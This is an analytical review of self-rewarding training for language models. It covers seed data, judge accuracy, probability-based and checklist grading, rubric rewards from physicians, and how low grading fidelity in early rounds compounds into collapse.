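| 72B: maths, ordinary self-rewarding | 48.6% | 57.1% | 58.7% | 58.5% | 55.8% | −1.3 |
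| 72B: judge accuracy on steps | 73.4% | 95.6% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.6% | 0.0 |

M0 is the base model and M1 is the model after training on the seed data. The maths figures are averages over six tests.

Before training on the seed data, the 72B model scored 16 points higher than the 7B model as a judge. Afterwards the difference was less than 3 points, and the self-rewarding loop then raised both models' maths scores by similar amounts. Over the three rounds, the 7B model gained 2.5, 0.4 and 1.5 points, while the 72B model gained 3.5, lost 0.1 and gained 1.3. The 7B model's poor judging at the start didn't limit its gains once it had about 4,000 gradings from a stronger model.

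These averages depend heavily on a few questions. Two of the six tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, have only 30 and 40 questions but count as much as the others. The 7B model's six extra correct answers on them account for 2.8 of its 4.4 points, and the 72B model's eight account for 3.8 of its 4.7. The researchers conclude that the larger model improves more stably, but on the four larger tests the 7B model gained more, about 2.6 points on average compared with 1.3 for the 72B model.

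The results for the ordinary self-rewarding baseline need the same caution, since the 72B model's apparent decline comes down to three questions on the two small tests. On the other four tests, the baseline gained 0.9 points at 7B and 0.2 at 72B, so step grading still did better at both sizes. The baseline scored whole solutions and had different seed judging data, and either difference could explain why it did worse. Even GPT-4o agreed with people far less when scoring solutions (0.32) than when comparing steps (0.88), so better seed data might not have been enough for the baseline to catch up.

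The judge accuracies of 93% and 96% are probably too high, because the test pairs came from the same pool as the training pairs and each contained the best and worst candidates the search had found. Any pair hard enough that o1's judgments conflicted with each other or with the reward model's had already been removed. In a more direct check, the 72B version of M1 chose the best of six of its own candidates at every step. This raised its maths average from 55.9% to 58.2%, although its accuracy fell slightly on two of the six tests.

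As far as this test can show, all of the improvement in judging came from the seed data. The loop itself didn't make either model a better judge. Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe a dip followed by a recovery, which they attribute to improving maths ability, but the 7B model's dip was only six pairs out of 500.

Training on the seed data also raised the maths scores by 15.2 points at 7B and 7.3 at 72B, both larger gains than those from the three rounds that followed. Most of the seed data was worked solutions, so the gradings may have contributed little to the gains. The researchers didn't vary the number of gradings, and they acknowledge that M1's abilities directly affect how well the later rounds work.

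### Learning to judge from 15% of the labels

In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024) varied the number of labels. They trained a separate reward model, so this isn't strictly self-rewarding training, but the reward model learns from its own judgments.

The reward model first trains on 15% of the labelled pairs in a preference dataset. It then labels the remaining pairs without seeing the original labels, and retrains on those where it is most confident. At first, a pair qualifies only if the model gives one answer more than a 55% chance of being good and the other less than 45%. Later rounds select pairs by the difference between the two probabilities, which is meant to include pairs whose answers are closer in quality. The process stops when too few pairs qualify.

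The researchers tried this with three models on four datasets. The table gives each model's average accuracy over the four.

| | 15% of labels | After self-labelling | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 60.5% | 68.4% | 68.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.6% | 70.6% | 70.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 63.6% | 70.3% | 71.4% |

Self-labelling recovered nearly all the benefit of the missing labels. The 13B model gained the least on average, 6.8 points compared with 9.0 for Llama 3 8B and 7.9 for Mistral, although Huang and colleagues suggest that larger models have more potential to improve this way. The 13B model also started highest, so it had less to recover.

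This worked surprisingly well given how weak the judges were at the start. On HH-RLHF, a set of human choices between assistant answers, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 56.9% to 68.6%. A judge with 57% accuracy is right only 14 percentage points more often than it is wrong, although its most confident verdicts are presumably more accurate. Some of the improvement may also come from the additional training alone, so more passes over the original 15% might have produced part of it.

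Training used more judgements than the 15% figure suggests. The researchers set aside 30% of each dataset for instruction tuning, using only the preferred answers, and 65% for the reward model. The seed was 15% of that 65%, so the tuning data and the seed together used the preferences in about 40% of each dataset. The seed alone was also large for a self-rewarding experiment, at roughly 11,500 pairs for HH-RLHF.

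For Llama 3 8B on HH-RLHF, the researchers also changed the size and source of the seed:

| Seed labels | Self-labelling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15%, from people | Yes | 68.56% |
| 15%, from GPT-4o | Yes | 67.64% |
| 60%, from people | Yes | 71.83% |
| 100%, from people | No | 70.45% |

Using four times as many human labels added 3.3 points, while replacing human labels with GPT-4o labels subtracted only 0.9. The researchers estimate that a human label costs 67 cents and a GPT-4o label a little over one cent, so a developer on a fixed budget would probably do better with GPT-4o.

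However, a better judge didn't lead to much better answers. After reinforcement learning with the self-labelled reward model, Llama 3 8B won 36% of MT-Bench comparisons with the instruction-tuned model it started from and lost 29%. It won 30% and lost 36% against a version trained with the full-label reward model.

### From 500 preferences to 6,000

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of seed size on a model that grades its own answers. Their seed consists of preference pairs rather than written gradings. After DPO on these pairs, the model labels its own answers with the implied reward, so the same seed trains it both to write answers and to judge them.

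Each run started from the same instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, which had a length-controlled win rate of 7.58%, and used a different share of the 60,000 pairs in UltraFeedback.

| Seed pairs | After DPO on the seed | After two more rounds | Gain from the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (about 500) | 7.85% | 10.36% | 2.51 |
| 1.7% (about 1,000) | 7.68% | 12.36% | 4.68 |
| 3.3% (2,000) | 9.03% | 16.23% | 7.20 |
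| 10% (about 6,000) | 11.37% | 18.52% | 7.15 |

Training on a seed of 500 or 1,000 preference pairs barely improved the model's answers, but the self-rewarding loop still improved them afterwards. The loop's gain rose with seed size up to 2,000 pairs and then levelled off. Pairs beyond 2,000 still helped, but only by improving the model that the loop started from. This pattern is tentative, because different samples of 2,000 pairs gave final win rates up to 2.6 points apart.

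Kim and colleagues emphasise that their model, with 3.3% of the labels, beat Zephyr-7B-beta, which had all of them. Their model scored 15.39% after three rounds of training, compared with Zephyr's 11.75%. But the two differed in more than the number of labels. Zephyr trained once on answers written by other models, whereas the self-labelling model trained on its own answers to some 58,000 additional prompts. The self-labelling model's answers were also much longer, averaging 2,749 characters after two rounds compared with Zephyr's 1,552. On MT-Bench, it scored 6.94, almost the same as Zephyr's 6.87.

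Other starting models gained less from 2,000 pairs. After DPO on the seed data, the loop added another 2.1 points for the 2.7B Phi-2, 0.9 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 1.1 for the 14B Phi-3. Llama's plain win rate rose by 9.5 points at the same time, so it may mostly have learned to write longer answers, as Mistral-7B-Instruct did when it was prompted to grade its own answers for training.

The researchers also ran the method with no seed pairs. They started from Mistral-7B-Instruct and calculated the implied reward by comparing that model's probabilities with those of the Mistral base model. The length-controlled win rate rose from 10.14% to 11.59%. The implied reward favours responses that Mistral AI's instruction tuning had made more likely, so that tuning supplied the judgements in this run. An instruction-tuned model can therefore supply its own seed, though the gain here was smaller than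 the other Mistral model got from 2,000 explicit preferences.

### Telling the four lessons apart

The model probably learned more than just the format from the step gradings. Zhang, Liu and colleagues put three worked examples in the prompt when they tested the base models, which should have shown them what a verdict looks like. The 7B model still chose the better step only 57% of the time, and training raised this to 93%. Learning a grading scale can't explain the gain, because comparing two steps doesn't use one. The remaining explanations are that the model learned from o1 and the reward model which steps are better, or that practice brought out an ability it already had.

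Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, argue that a model's ability to evaluate its own answers is largely present before it is trained to do so. They asked Qwen3-4B-Base to answer open-ended prompts and predict the scores that GPT-5.4 would give its answers for five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. With only a few examples in the prompt, agreement between the predicted and actual scores was between 0.50 and 0.70 on three benchmarks, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. After training on 160 prompts, agreement was between 0.61 and 0.75.

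One phase of this training addresses how the model uses the scoring scale. Most answers receive middling scores, so a random sample of gradings would teach the model to predict the middle. The researchers instead sampled evenly across low, middle and high scores, and in this phase trained the model only to predict scores, not to produce the answers. This is similar to removing surplus 4s from Llama 2 70B's seed data, but here GPT-5.4 supplied the target scores, so the model could also learn GPT-5.4's preferences.

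The result is weaker evidence for self-rewarding training than it first appears. The untrained model agreed most with GPT-5.4 on AlpacaEval, where GPT-5.4 rated its answers highly, and much less on the two benchmarks where the ratings were lower. A model that gave all its own answers high scores would show the same pattern. The agreement measure also doesn't test whether the model can rank several answers to one prompt. GPT-5.4 scored several answers to each of the 160 prompts, so it made more than 160 judgements.

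Huang and colleagues replaced human labels with GPT-4o's, which gives the clearest comparison between human preferences and a stronger model's judgments. Performance dropped only slightly, which suggests that GPT-4o's labels could supply most of what the judge learned from the human seed data. But GPT-4o was itself trained on human preferences, so the experiment doesn't show that a judge can be trained without them.

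Kim and colleagues describe their 2,000 seed pairs as human-labelled, but the labels are ratings from a stronger model, GPT-4, taken from the UltraFeedback dataset. The pairs may therefore have taught Mistral the preferences of the model family that later graded it on AlpacaEval 2, in which case part of its gain on that benchmark is distillation.

*Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) uses neither human preference labels nor a stronger teacher model. It trains Llama-3-70B-Instruct as a judge on pairs in which one answer is constructed to be worse, so the correct verdict is known. The model writes its own judgments and is trained on those that reach the correct verdict. Over several rounds, its RewardBench score rose from 75.4 to 88.3, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey. Training the same model on about 10,000 human annotations gave 85.6. However, Meta had already trained this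 model on human preferences, so the result shows only that a strong instruction-tuned model may need no new human preference labels.

Smaller judges may not need a stronger model's gradings if they have reliable labels to train on. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters, with and without an initial set of gradings from a stronger model. At both sizes, the two versions averaged within a point of each other on one group of four tests when they scored answers one at a time. Both versions used 26,000 examples for reinforcement learning, several times the number of gradings in any of the self-rewarding seeds.

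## Grading against written criteria

Researchers can give the judge they have an easier task instead of training a better one. When a small model scores two answers 4 out of 5, it may be unable to tell them apart, or its preference may be too slight to show in a whole-number score. Both seem to happen. Small instruction-tuned models judge much better when asked in other ways, but most base models still do little better than guessing.

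### Reading the grade from probabilities

In *IPO*, Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked models whether an answer was good and graded it by the probability of "Yes" rather than "No". This is much like the multiple-choice grading that Song and colleagues tested. A model that would call two answers good might still give "Yes" a probability of 0.80 for one and 0.74 for the other, which is enough to rank them.

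They compared these grades on RewardBench with scores out of 5, the format Yuan and colleagues used.

| Model | Base, Yes/No | Instruct, Yes/No | Instruct, Yes/No (four categories) | Instruct, scores out of 5 (four categories) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53% | 66% | 71.5% | 24.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57% | 69% | 76.9% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57% | 69% | 69.1% | 31.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 70% | 78.1% | 17.4% |
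| Qwen2.5 3B | 59% | 71% | 68.5% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73% | 82% | 77.7% | 49.8% |

The whole-number percentages are plain averages over the benchmark's 23 subsets. The others are averages over chat, code, maths and safety.

The accuracies for scores out of 5 understate how well the models judge, because a verdict counted as correct only if the better answer scored higher, and the models often gave both answers the same score. If Mistral was right on at least half of the pairs it scored differently, at least 65% of its pairs were ties or had no usable score. Ties waste prompts in a self-rewarding loop, but they don't produce wrong labels. The problem isn't limited to small models, since GPT-4o mini's accuracy was 54.4% with scores and 82.6% with the Yes/No method.

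Garg and colleagues didn't test scoring on base models because the method "performs very poorly" on them. With the Yes/No method, five of the six base models reached only 53–59% accuracy, and the instruction-tuned version of each did 9 to 13 points better, so an awkward format can't be the only reason base models judge badly. The sixth base model, Qwen2.5 7B, was more accurate than every tuned model in the table except its own tuned version. Size doesn't explain this, since the Llama 3 8B base model was no better than the 3B one.

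The maths results on RewardBench are hard to believe. The tuned Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters picked the right solution 88% and 98% of the time, compared with 56% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On the maths part of RM-Bench, which varies the style of answers separately from their correctness, the same three models scored 48%, 49% and 58%. The small Llama models were probably responding to a difference in style between RewardBench's right and wrong solutions.

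The Yes/No method also uses some outside judgement. A GPT model wrote several versions of the question for each category, and Garg and colleagues chose among them using 50 labelled pairs per category from RewardBench itself. One of their questions for unsafe requests describes the response as a refusal, and the better answer to these requests is usually a refusal.

The grades were still useful for training. Garg and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for one round on its own answers to 4,000 prompts. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on a sample of AlpacaEval rose from 68.0% to 69.6% with scores out of 5, and to 78.2% with Yes/No grades. Labels from an external reward model raised it to 77.4%. These win rates aren't length-controlled, and each comes from a single run, but the gap between the two grading formats is large.

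A Llama 3.2 1B base model averaged 7.8% over five tests after light instruction tuning. Self-rewarding training lowered that average to 5.9% with scores and raised it to 13.2% with Yes/No grades. Nearly all of the rise came from ARC-Easy, where accuracy went from 22% to 46%. The tuned model started near chance on these multiple-choice questions, so part of the gain may come from learning to give a usable answer. On AlpacaEval, it reached only 2.8% with its own grades and 7.2% with the external reward model's. A model this weak may need better candidate answers as much as a better judge.

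### Judging without a verdict

Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, graded answers without asking the model to judge them. The model receives only the answer and predicts the instruction that produced it. The grade is the word overlap between the predicted and real instructions, so an answer to the wrong question gets a low grade.

Thirteen instruction-tuned models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, were tested on choosing the best of four answers. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, but the models averaged 17% when they rated each answer, 21% when they ranked all four and 20% when they compared them in pairs. One model with a billion parameters was right only 1.7% of the time in pairwise comparisons. Random choices would have done far better, so it must usually have failed to give a usable verdict.

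Having the models guess the instruction from an answer, without any written criteria, raised the average to 34.5%. About three-fifths of the improvement came from the questions that test whether an answer stays on topic, where the models reached 60%. They improved on the other groups too, but only to about chance, with 28% on factual accuracy, 27% on maths and 23% on following precise instructions. The models may still be able to judge these other qualities, since a wrong number in an answer may not change the instruction that a model would guess from it. But a self-rewarding model chooses among its own answers, and when these are all on topic, as they often will be, this signal may be weak.

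### Checklists for writing tasks

A checklist makes grading easier by specifying what the judge should look for. In *ACE-RL*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) used checklists to train models on long writing tasks. They collected 32,000 requests that people had made to chatbots and had Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model than those being trained, write an average of 5.5 checklist questions for each. The questions cover what the user asked for and what they might reasonably expect.

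For each question, the judge gives the response 1 point if it fully meets the requirement, 0.5 if it partly meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The average of these scores makes up half of the reward. The other half depends on how close the response is to a target length, which the larger model also chose. A response within 20% of the target gets full marks for length, and one that is 50% too long gets 0.86.

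Chen and colleagues trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead of DPO. The model writes 32 responses to each request, and each response gets an advantage:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{average reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all 32 responses to a request get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that request, just as a tie produces no preference pair for DPO.

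Their main test was WritingBench, which has 1,000 writing tasks. They compared checklists with a judge that gave each response an overall score.

| Model in training | Judge | Before training | Overall scores | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-thinking | Qwen3-4B | 72.43 | 78.16 | 81.76 |
| Qwen3-4B-thinking | Qwen3-8B | 72.43 | 79.65 | 82.56 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B | 44.58 | 59.57 | 71.30 |
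| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | 44.58 | 61.25 | 75.68 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that Qwen3-4B-thinking did better with its own checklist grades than with overall scores from the 8B judge. A more direct comparison uses the model as its own judge in both cases. The model gained 5.7 points with overall scores and 9.3 with checklists, so more than half of the improvement didn't need a checklist. Still, adding checklists helped this model more than doubling the size of the judge did.

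The judge's ability can matter more with checklists than with overall scores. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, replacing the 4B judge with the 8B one added 1.7 points when the judge gave overall scores and 4.4 points when it used checklists. The larger judge may have been better at checking the criteria, which often require some judgement.

WritingBench favours checklist training in two ways. It grades responses against criteria written for each task, much as the training did. Some of its tasks also have length requirements, and Chen and colleagues mention no length reward for the runs with overall scores. They report that human evaluators also preferred the checklist-trained 4B model, so the advantage probably isn't just an artefact of the benchmark.

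### What the checklists add

The checklists contain a good deal of the larger model's knowledge. One user wanted to explore a fictional theocracy in which everyone wears a collar from birth. The checklist includes questions about the collar's psychological impact and about tensions such as freedom versus security, neither of which the user had mentioned. A 4B model that grades with this checklist is applying the larger model's standards for a good answer, even if it assigns every grade itself.

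The checklists also add a lot of outside input. Training ran for 200 steps with 64 requests each, so the judge used checklists for about 12,800 requests, with roughly 70,000 questions in total. It graded 32 responses to each request, giving about 2.2 million verdicts. This uses outside help efficiently, because the judge can apply one question to any number of responses. But 70,000 questions is still far more than the 2,000 or so example gradings that self-rewarding experiments without checklists often start from.

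After training on its own checklist grades, the 4B model scored 81.76 on WritingBench, compared with 73.63 for Qwen3-235B-A22B and 81.45 for that model's thinking version, so it wasn't simply learning to copy the larger model. Listing what a good response should contain is apparently easier than writing one.

Checklists can also help by breaking one difficult verdict into several easier ones. Suppose one answer meets all five criteria and another meets only two, and the judge is right about any single criterion 70% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, the better answer gets the higher total 69% of the time, the worse one does 12% of the time, and they tie 19% of the time. When the totals differ, the better answer has the higher one 85% of the time.

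The benefit shrinks if the mistakes have a common cause. A judge that tends to approve anything in a long, confident answer may make the same mistake on all five criteria.

Chen and colleagues found that overall scores varied less within each group of responses than checklist rewards did, and they take this as evidence that overall scores don't separate good responses from bad ones. But GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, so a narrow range is a problem only if the judge gives many ties or the small differences are mostly noise.

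Averaging several overall scores could reduce both problems without outside criteria. A general checklist, with the same questions for every request, might also help. The points-based grading instructions that improved Llama 2 70B's judging were already close to such a checklist. Chen and colleagues don't report comparisons with either alternative, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the content of the checklists they tested.

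### Criteria from physicians

Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, used criteria from human experts to train a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The criteria come from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 medical conversations that physicians annotated. Each conversation has about 11 criteria, and each criterion is worth a number of points, which can be negative. The reward is

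$$S = \frac{\text{points from the criteria that the answer meets}}{\text{sum of all positive points}}$$

with values below 0 or above 1 moved to the nearest limit.

Ye and colleagues trained the model on 4,000 of the easier conversations, which had about 44,000 criteria in all. They then tested it on the 1,000 hardest, with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

| | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.147 |
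| Fixed copy of Qwen3-32B as judge | 0.446 |
| Current model as judge | 0.486 |
| Current model as judge, with more random grading | 0.500 |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 0.462 |

Most of the gain didn't depend on updating the judge, since using a fixed copy of the starting model as the judge raised the score by 0.299. In two other runs, the judge changed with the model, which added another 0.040 and 0.054. These runs differed only in the randomness of the judge's word sampling, which made almost no difference to Qwen3-32B's grading accuracy in a separate test. The gap between them is therefore probably noise, and some of their advantage over the fixed judge may be too.

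The criteria worked much better than example answers. When Ye and colleagues trained the same model to imitate HealthBench's ideal answers, its score fell from 0.199 to almost zero. For that test, they used Kimi K2, another language model, as the grader and switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, so the figures aren't comparable with those in the table.

Qwen3-32B was a lenient judge, scoring its own original answers 0.288, nearly twice the 0.147 that GPT-4.1 gave them. Leniency that applies equally to every answer cancels out in GRPO, which uses only score differences within a group. However, Qwen3-32B's answers grew until they reached the length limit, and they became less concise and readable. They may have grown because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion.

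Ye and colleagues also tested whether a weaker model benefits more from a teacher. They collected 1,000 of GPT-4.1's verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion and used them as extra training data. Training on these verdicts alone raised a measure of agreement with physicians from 0.627 to 0.651 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.670 to 0.684 for Qwen3-32B. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709.

Better grading improved only the smaller model's answers. When Ye and colleagues added the verdicts to the main training, Qwen3-8B's score on the hard conversations rose from 0.354 to 0.380, with Qwen3-32B as the grader, while Qwen3-32B's own score fell. They suggest that the larger model could already grade well enough, so the extra task only interfered. This is plausible, but the 8B model's gain is small, and its combined training broke down after about 600 steps because its answers became repetitive.

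Qwen3-32B also improved when it trained on 4,000 synthetic conversations with their own criteria, but less than it did with the HealthBench data. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the expert data. The two datasets had different conversations as well as different criteria, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the physicians' criteria.

### Checking the judge and writing new criteria

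A judge can apply good criteria badly. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, compares its own answers in pairs against a limited set of criteria. According to Guo (2025), the model must first judge well on tasks with objective results, such as code that must pass tests. These results are an outside check on its verdicts that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

The check can't cover everything the judge has to grade. Kimi gives maths and competition coding as examples of tasks with checkable results, and research reports as an example of work that usually has none. The method relies on better judgement on the first kind of task carrying over to the second. This may partly happen, but skill in a checkable subject doesn't guarantee good judging even within that subject. Garg and colleagues found that models specialised for maths judged maths answers worse than general models did,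 although they suspect the specialised models were just bad at giving Yes/No replies.

Some newer methods also train a model to write the criteria. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), EvoRubrics trains the criteria writer together with the answering model, while Rubric ARM and RUBRIC ARROW alternate between training the criteria writer and training the judge. This could reduce the need for physicians or a larger model, but the criteria writer still needs something to learn from. The survey classifies the reward in Baichuan M2, a medical model that uses generated criteria, as human-grounded because it depends on medical records, conversations and existing standards.

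The prompt in *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) has a model read reports of an AI agent's failed and successful runs, then propose new criteria that the successful runs meet and the failed ones mostly don't. The model also sharpens criteria that apply to nearly every run, because these can't separate good runs from bad ones. Nobody has to write the criteria by hand, but the runs must already be labelled as successes or failures. If people or automatic tests labelled them, the outside judgement is in the labels instead of the criteria.

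## Does a weak start fade over later rounds or grow worse?

A model that judges badly at the start trains on bad labels in its first round. Later rounds might repair the damage, since each one brings new answers and a changed judge, or make it worse, since that judge has learned from the bad labels.

The effect of a weak start can grow or fade, depending on whether one looks at the quality of the model's answers or its confidence in them. In a 2026 experiment, Zhu and colleagues corrupted the grades in the first round of training and found that the damage to answer quality grew over the next two. *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, also from 2026, proves that the influence of a poor start on the model's confidence shrinks exponentially from round to round.

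### Flipping grades in the first round

Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B for three rounds on questions from SafeRLHF, a public dataset for safety training. In each round, the model writes five answers to a question and grades each as safe or unsafe. Under its instructions, an answer to a harmful request is safe only if it refuses directly. GPT-5 also grades these answers, and the researchers treat its grades as correct. They measure answer quality as the share of answers GPT-5 grades as safe.

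Self-reward fidelity is the agreement between the two sets of grades:

$$\text{fidelity} = \text{average of } \big(1 - |\,o(x,y) - r(x,y)\,|\big)$$

Here o is GPT-5's grade and r is the model's, both between 0 and 1. Every grade in this experiment is either 0 or 1, so fidelity is the share of answers on which the two grades match.

The starting model's fidelity was 84.8%. To lower it, the researchers flipped a random fraction of the grades that matched GPT-5's. Flipping 15% of them, for example, lowered fidelity to 72.1%. They flipped grades only in the first round. The model then trained for two more rounds on its own unaltered grades, so any decline in those rounds must come from what it learned in the first.

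With no grades flipped, answer quality rose from 89.9% to 92.2% over the three rounds, and fidelity rose to 91.1%. When the researchers corrected some of the model's wrong grades, quality reached 95.6%. Flipping grades had the opposite effect. The table gives changes in answer quality in percentage points, with the first-round changes calculated from the other reported figures.

| Fidelity of first-round grades | Round 1 | Rounds 2 and 3 | All three rounds | Rounds 2 and 3 with a frozen judge |
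|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +1.9 | −1.6 | +0.3 | About 0 |
| 76.3% | +1.1 | −7.2 | −6.1 | About 0 |
| 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −13.3 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −78.3 | −6.0 |

The first round still improved the answers at 80.6% and 76.3% fidelity, and at 72.1% it lowered the score by only half a point. A developer who checked the model after one round would have seen little reason to worry. Nearly all the damage came in later rounds, after the grade flipping had stopped.

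At 17.0% fidelity, the grades were wrong far more often than right, so the model learned from them to give unsafe answers. After three rounds, only 11.6% of its answers were safe.

The three-round result changes from a small gain to a clear loss somewhere between 80.6% and 76.3% fidelity. The exact threshold is uncertain because the results don't get steadily worse as fidelity falls. At 67.8%, the model lost 9.2 points in the last two rounds, less than the 12.8 it lost at 72.1%. Individual runs may well vary by a few points.

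### Why the damage grew

For the table's last column, a frozen copy of the starting model judged the answers in the second and third rounds, while the answering model kept training as before. At 72.1% fidelity, the answering model lost another 0.1 points with this frozen judge, compared with 12.8 when it judged its own answers. Most of the later damage therefore came from changes in the judge.

The comparison is limited because the frozen judge never learned from the flipped grades. Its fidelity was still 84.8%, so the answering model went back to fairly good labels after one bad round. A frozen judge that started out poor would keep giving poor labels. Answer quality stayed flat through two rounds of better labels, so they didn't repair the earlier damage.

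When no grades were flipped, answer quality reached about 91.5% with a frozen judge, 0.7 points below the result with a changing judge. Letting the judge change with the model therefore raised quality by less than a point in a good run but lowered it by almost 13 points in a bad one.

Zhu and colleagues explain how training on answers can damage the judge. Each training step moves the model's weights in the direction that improves its answers according to the labels. To a first approximation, the effect on judging is

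$$\text{change in judging loss} \approx -\eta \; \big(\nabla L_{\text{judging}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{answers}}\big)$$

where η is the step size, and each gradient ∇L is the direction in which that loss rises fastest. If the two gradients point broadly the same way, their product is positive, and a step that improves the answers also improves the judging. Bad labels can turn the answer gradient so far that the product becomes negative. The same step then makes the judge worse, and the judge supplies worse labels for the next round.

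The proof covers only a single small step, so the evidence that the errors build up over several rounds comes from the experiment.

### What 80% fidelity means

A fidelity of 84.8% is lower than a judge would get by approving every answer. GPT-5 rated 89.9% of the starting model's answers safe, so such a judge would have a fidelity of 89.9%, though it would produce no preference pairs.

Most of the answers that the starting model called unsafe were safe by GPT-5's standard. Unsafe answers made up 10.1% of the total, and the model misgraded 15.2% of all answers. Even if it caught every unsafe answer, so that all its mistakes were safe answers it called unsafe, only about 40% of its "unsafe" grades would be right. The loop probably improved the model anyway because many of the bad pairs contained two safe answers. Such a pair wastes some training but doesn't teach the model to be unsafe.

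This makes the threshold hard to apply elsewhere. The two Mistral-7B judges scored roughly 50% and 60% on RewardBench, but those scores measure how often they picked the better of two answers and are not directly comparable to a fidelity of 80%. The threshold may also be quite different on a task where half of the answers are bad.

Fidelity can be estimated from a small sample of answers. Zhu and colleagues did this repeatedly for a trained Llama-3.1-8B, using an outside judge to grade the answers. Their estimates had a standard deviation of about 2 points with 64 answers and about 1 point with 256. A developer could check fidelity after each round for far less than it costs to label the training data, and might catch a decline before the answers get much worse.

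### A model that collapsed on its own grades

Llama-3.2-3B was below its threshold even with no flipped grades. Its starting answer quality of 88.6% was almost the same as the 8B model's, but its fidelity was only 71.8%. After three rounds of ordinary self-rewarding training, its answer quality had fallen to 45.4% and its fidelity to 44.4%.

To find this model's threshold, the researchers had to correct some of its grades. Correcting 10% or 20% of the wrong grades raised fidelity to between 74.6% and 77.4%, but answer quality stopped improving and could fall in later rounds. Correcting 30% raised fidelity to about 80%, and the model improved for a round or two before levelling off. Zhu and colleagues describe the threshold as shifted from that of the 8B model. Both models start to improve at around 80% fidelity, so the main difference seems to be how many grades the researchers had to correct.

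However, the two models lost very different amounts below that level. The 3B model lost 43 points from a starting fidelity of 71.8%, while the 8B model lost 13 from a fidelity of 72.1%. This is probably because the 8B model's extra errors were random and stopped after the first round. The 3B model's errors came from its own grading, so they probably followed a pattern and recurred each time it graded. For instance, if it tended to mark refusals as unsafe, each round would train it to refuse less. The researchers don't report which answers it misjudged.

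Changes in the judge caused much of this collapse too. In another run, the researchers halved the part of each update that would change the model's verdicts on 16 fixed answers, and answer quality ended at 84.4% instead of 45.4%. The method needs no outside labels, but the model still ended about 4 points below where it began.

Parameter count doesn't explain which models collapsed. Qwen3-4B, only slightly larger than the failed Llama model, ended with almost 97% of its answers safe, the best result of the four models tested. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 86.6% to 90.1%.

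A start can also be strong for one task and weak for another. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the 8B Llama model's fidelity began at 70.2% and fell during ordinary training. Qwen3-4B's fidelity began at 89.4% there, and its answer quality rose from 62.4% to 69.6%. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B improved by 2.4 points from a starting fidelity of 78.5%. The 8B Llama model started at roughly the same fidelity on the safety task but got worse.

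Good starting fidelity doesn't guarantee a stable run. Zhu and colleagues found that manipulating only the training prompts could make models that normally improve get worse over successive rounds.

### A theorem about confidence

The theoretical paper describes the starting model by its condition number, which measures how spread out its answers are. For the model after round t, this is

$$\kappa_t = \text{average over prompts of } \frac{1}{\pi_t(y^*_t \mid x)}$$

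where y* is the answer that the model considers most likely. If the top answer has a probability of 0.5 on every prompt, the condition number is 2. If it has a probability of 0.01, the condition number is 100. A completely certain model has a condition number of 1.

The condition number can be very large for ordinary text. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003 as a whole. If that is the top answer, the condition number is about 38,000. A high condition number doesn't always mean a poor model, because the probability may be spread over many good ways to phrase the reply.

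*Why Self-Rewarding Works* first shows that a single round can fail badly. A model fails on a prompt if, after training, it gives its own top answer a probability of 0.5 or less. For any training algorithm, there is a problem on which the failure rate is at least about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log |\Pi|}{n}}$$

where n is the number of training samples and |Π| is the number of models that training could choose from. The formula leaves out constants and some logarithmic factors. A start with four times the condition number doubles the bound, and four times as many samples halve it. The proof constructs the problem to be as hard as possible, so a typical problem may be much easier.

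The second result covers T rounds. With high probability, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma \delta \sqrt{n}} \left[ \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}} + \frac{\sqrt{\kappa_0}}{\big(1 + \sqrt{nc}\,\big)^{(T-1)/2}} \right]$$

The constant c is the lowest probability that the model gives its top answer on any prompt in any round. The margin γ is the smallest gap in log probability between the top answer and the runner-up. Only the second term in the brackets contains the starting condition number, and that term shrinks exponentially as T grows. The first term remains regardless of the number of rounds.

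The theorem assumes that c and γ are both greater than zero and that training can reach the ideal updated model. The weight β on staying close to the previous model must be at most on the order of 1/√n. Training also has to match the sizes of the reward differences, whereas the usual DPO loss uses only which answer won. The proof covers finite sets of models and a simple family called linear softmax models. As stated in the paper, it doesn't extend to transformers, which all the self-rewarding experiments use.

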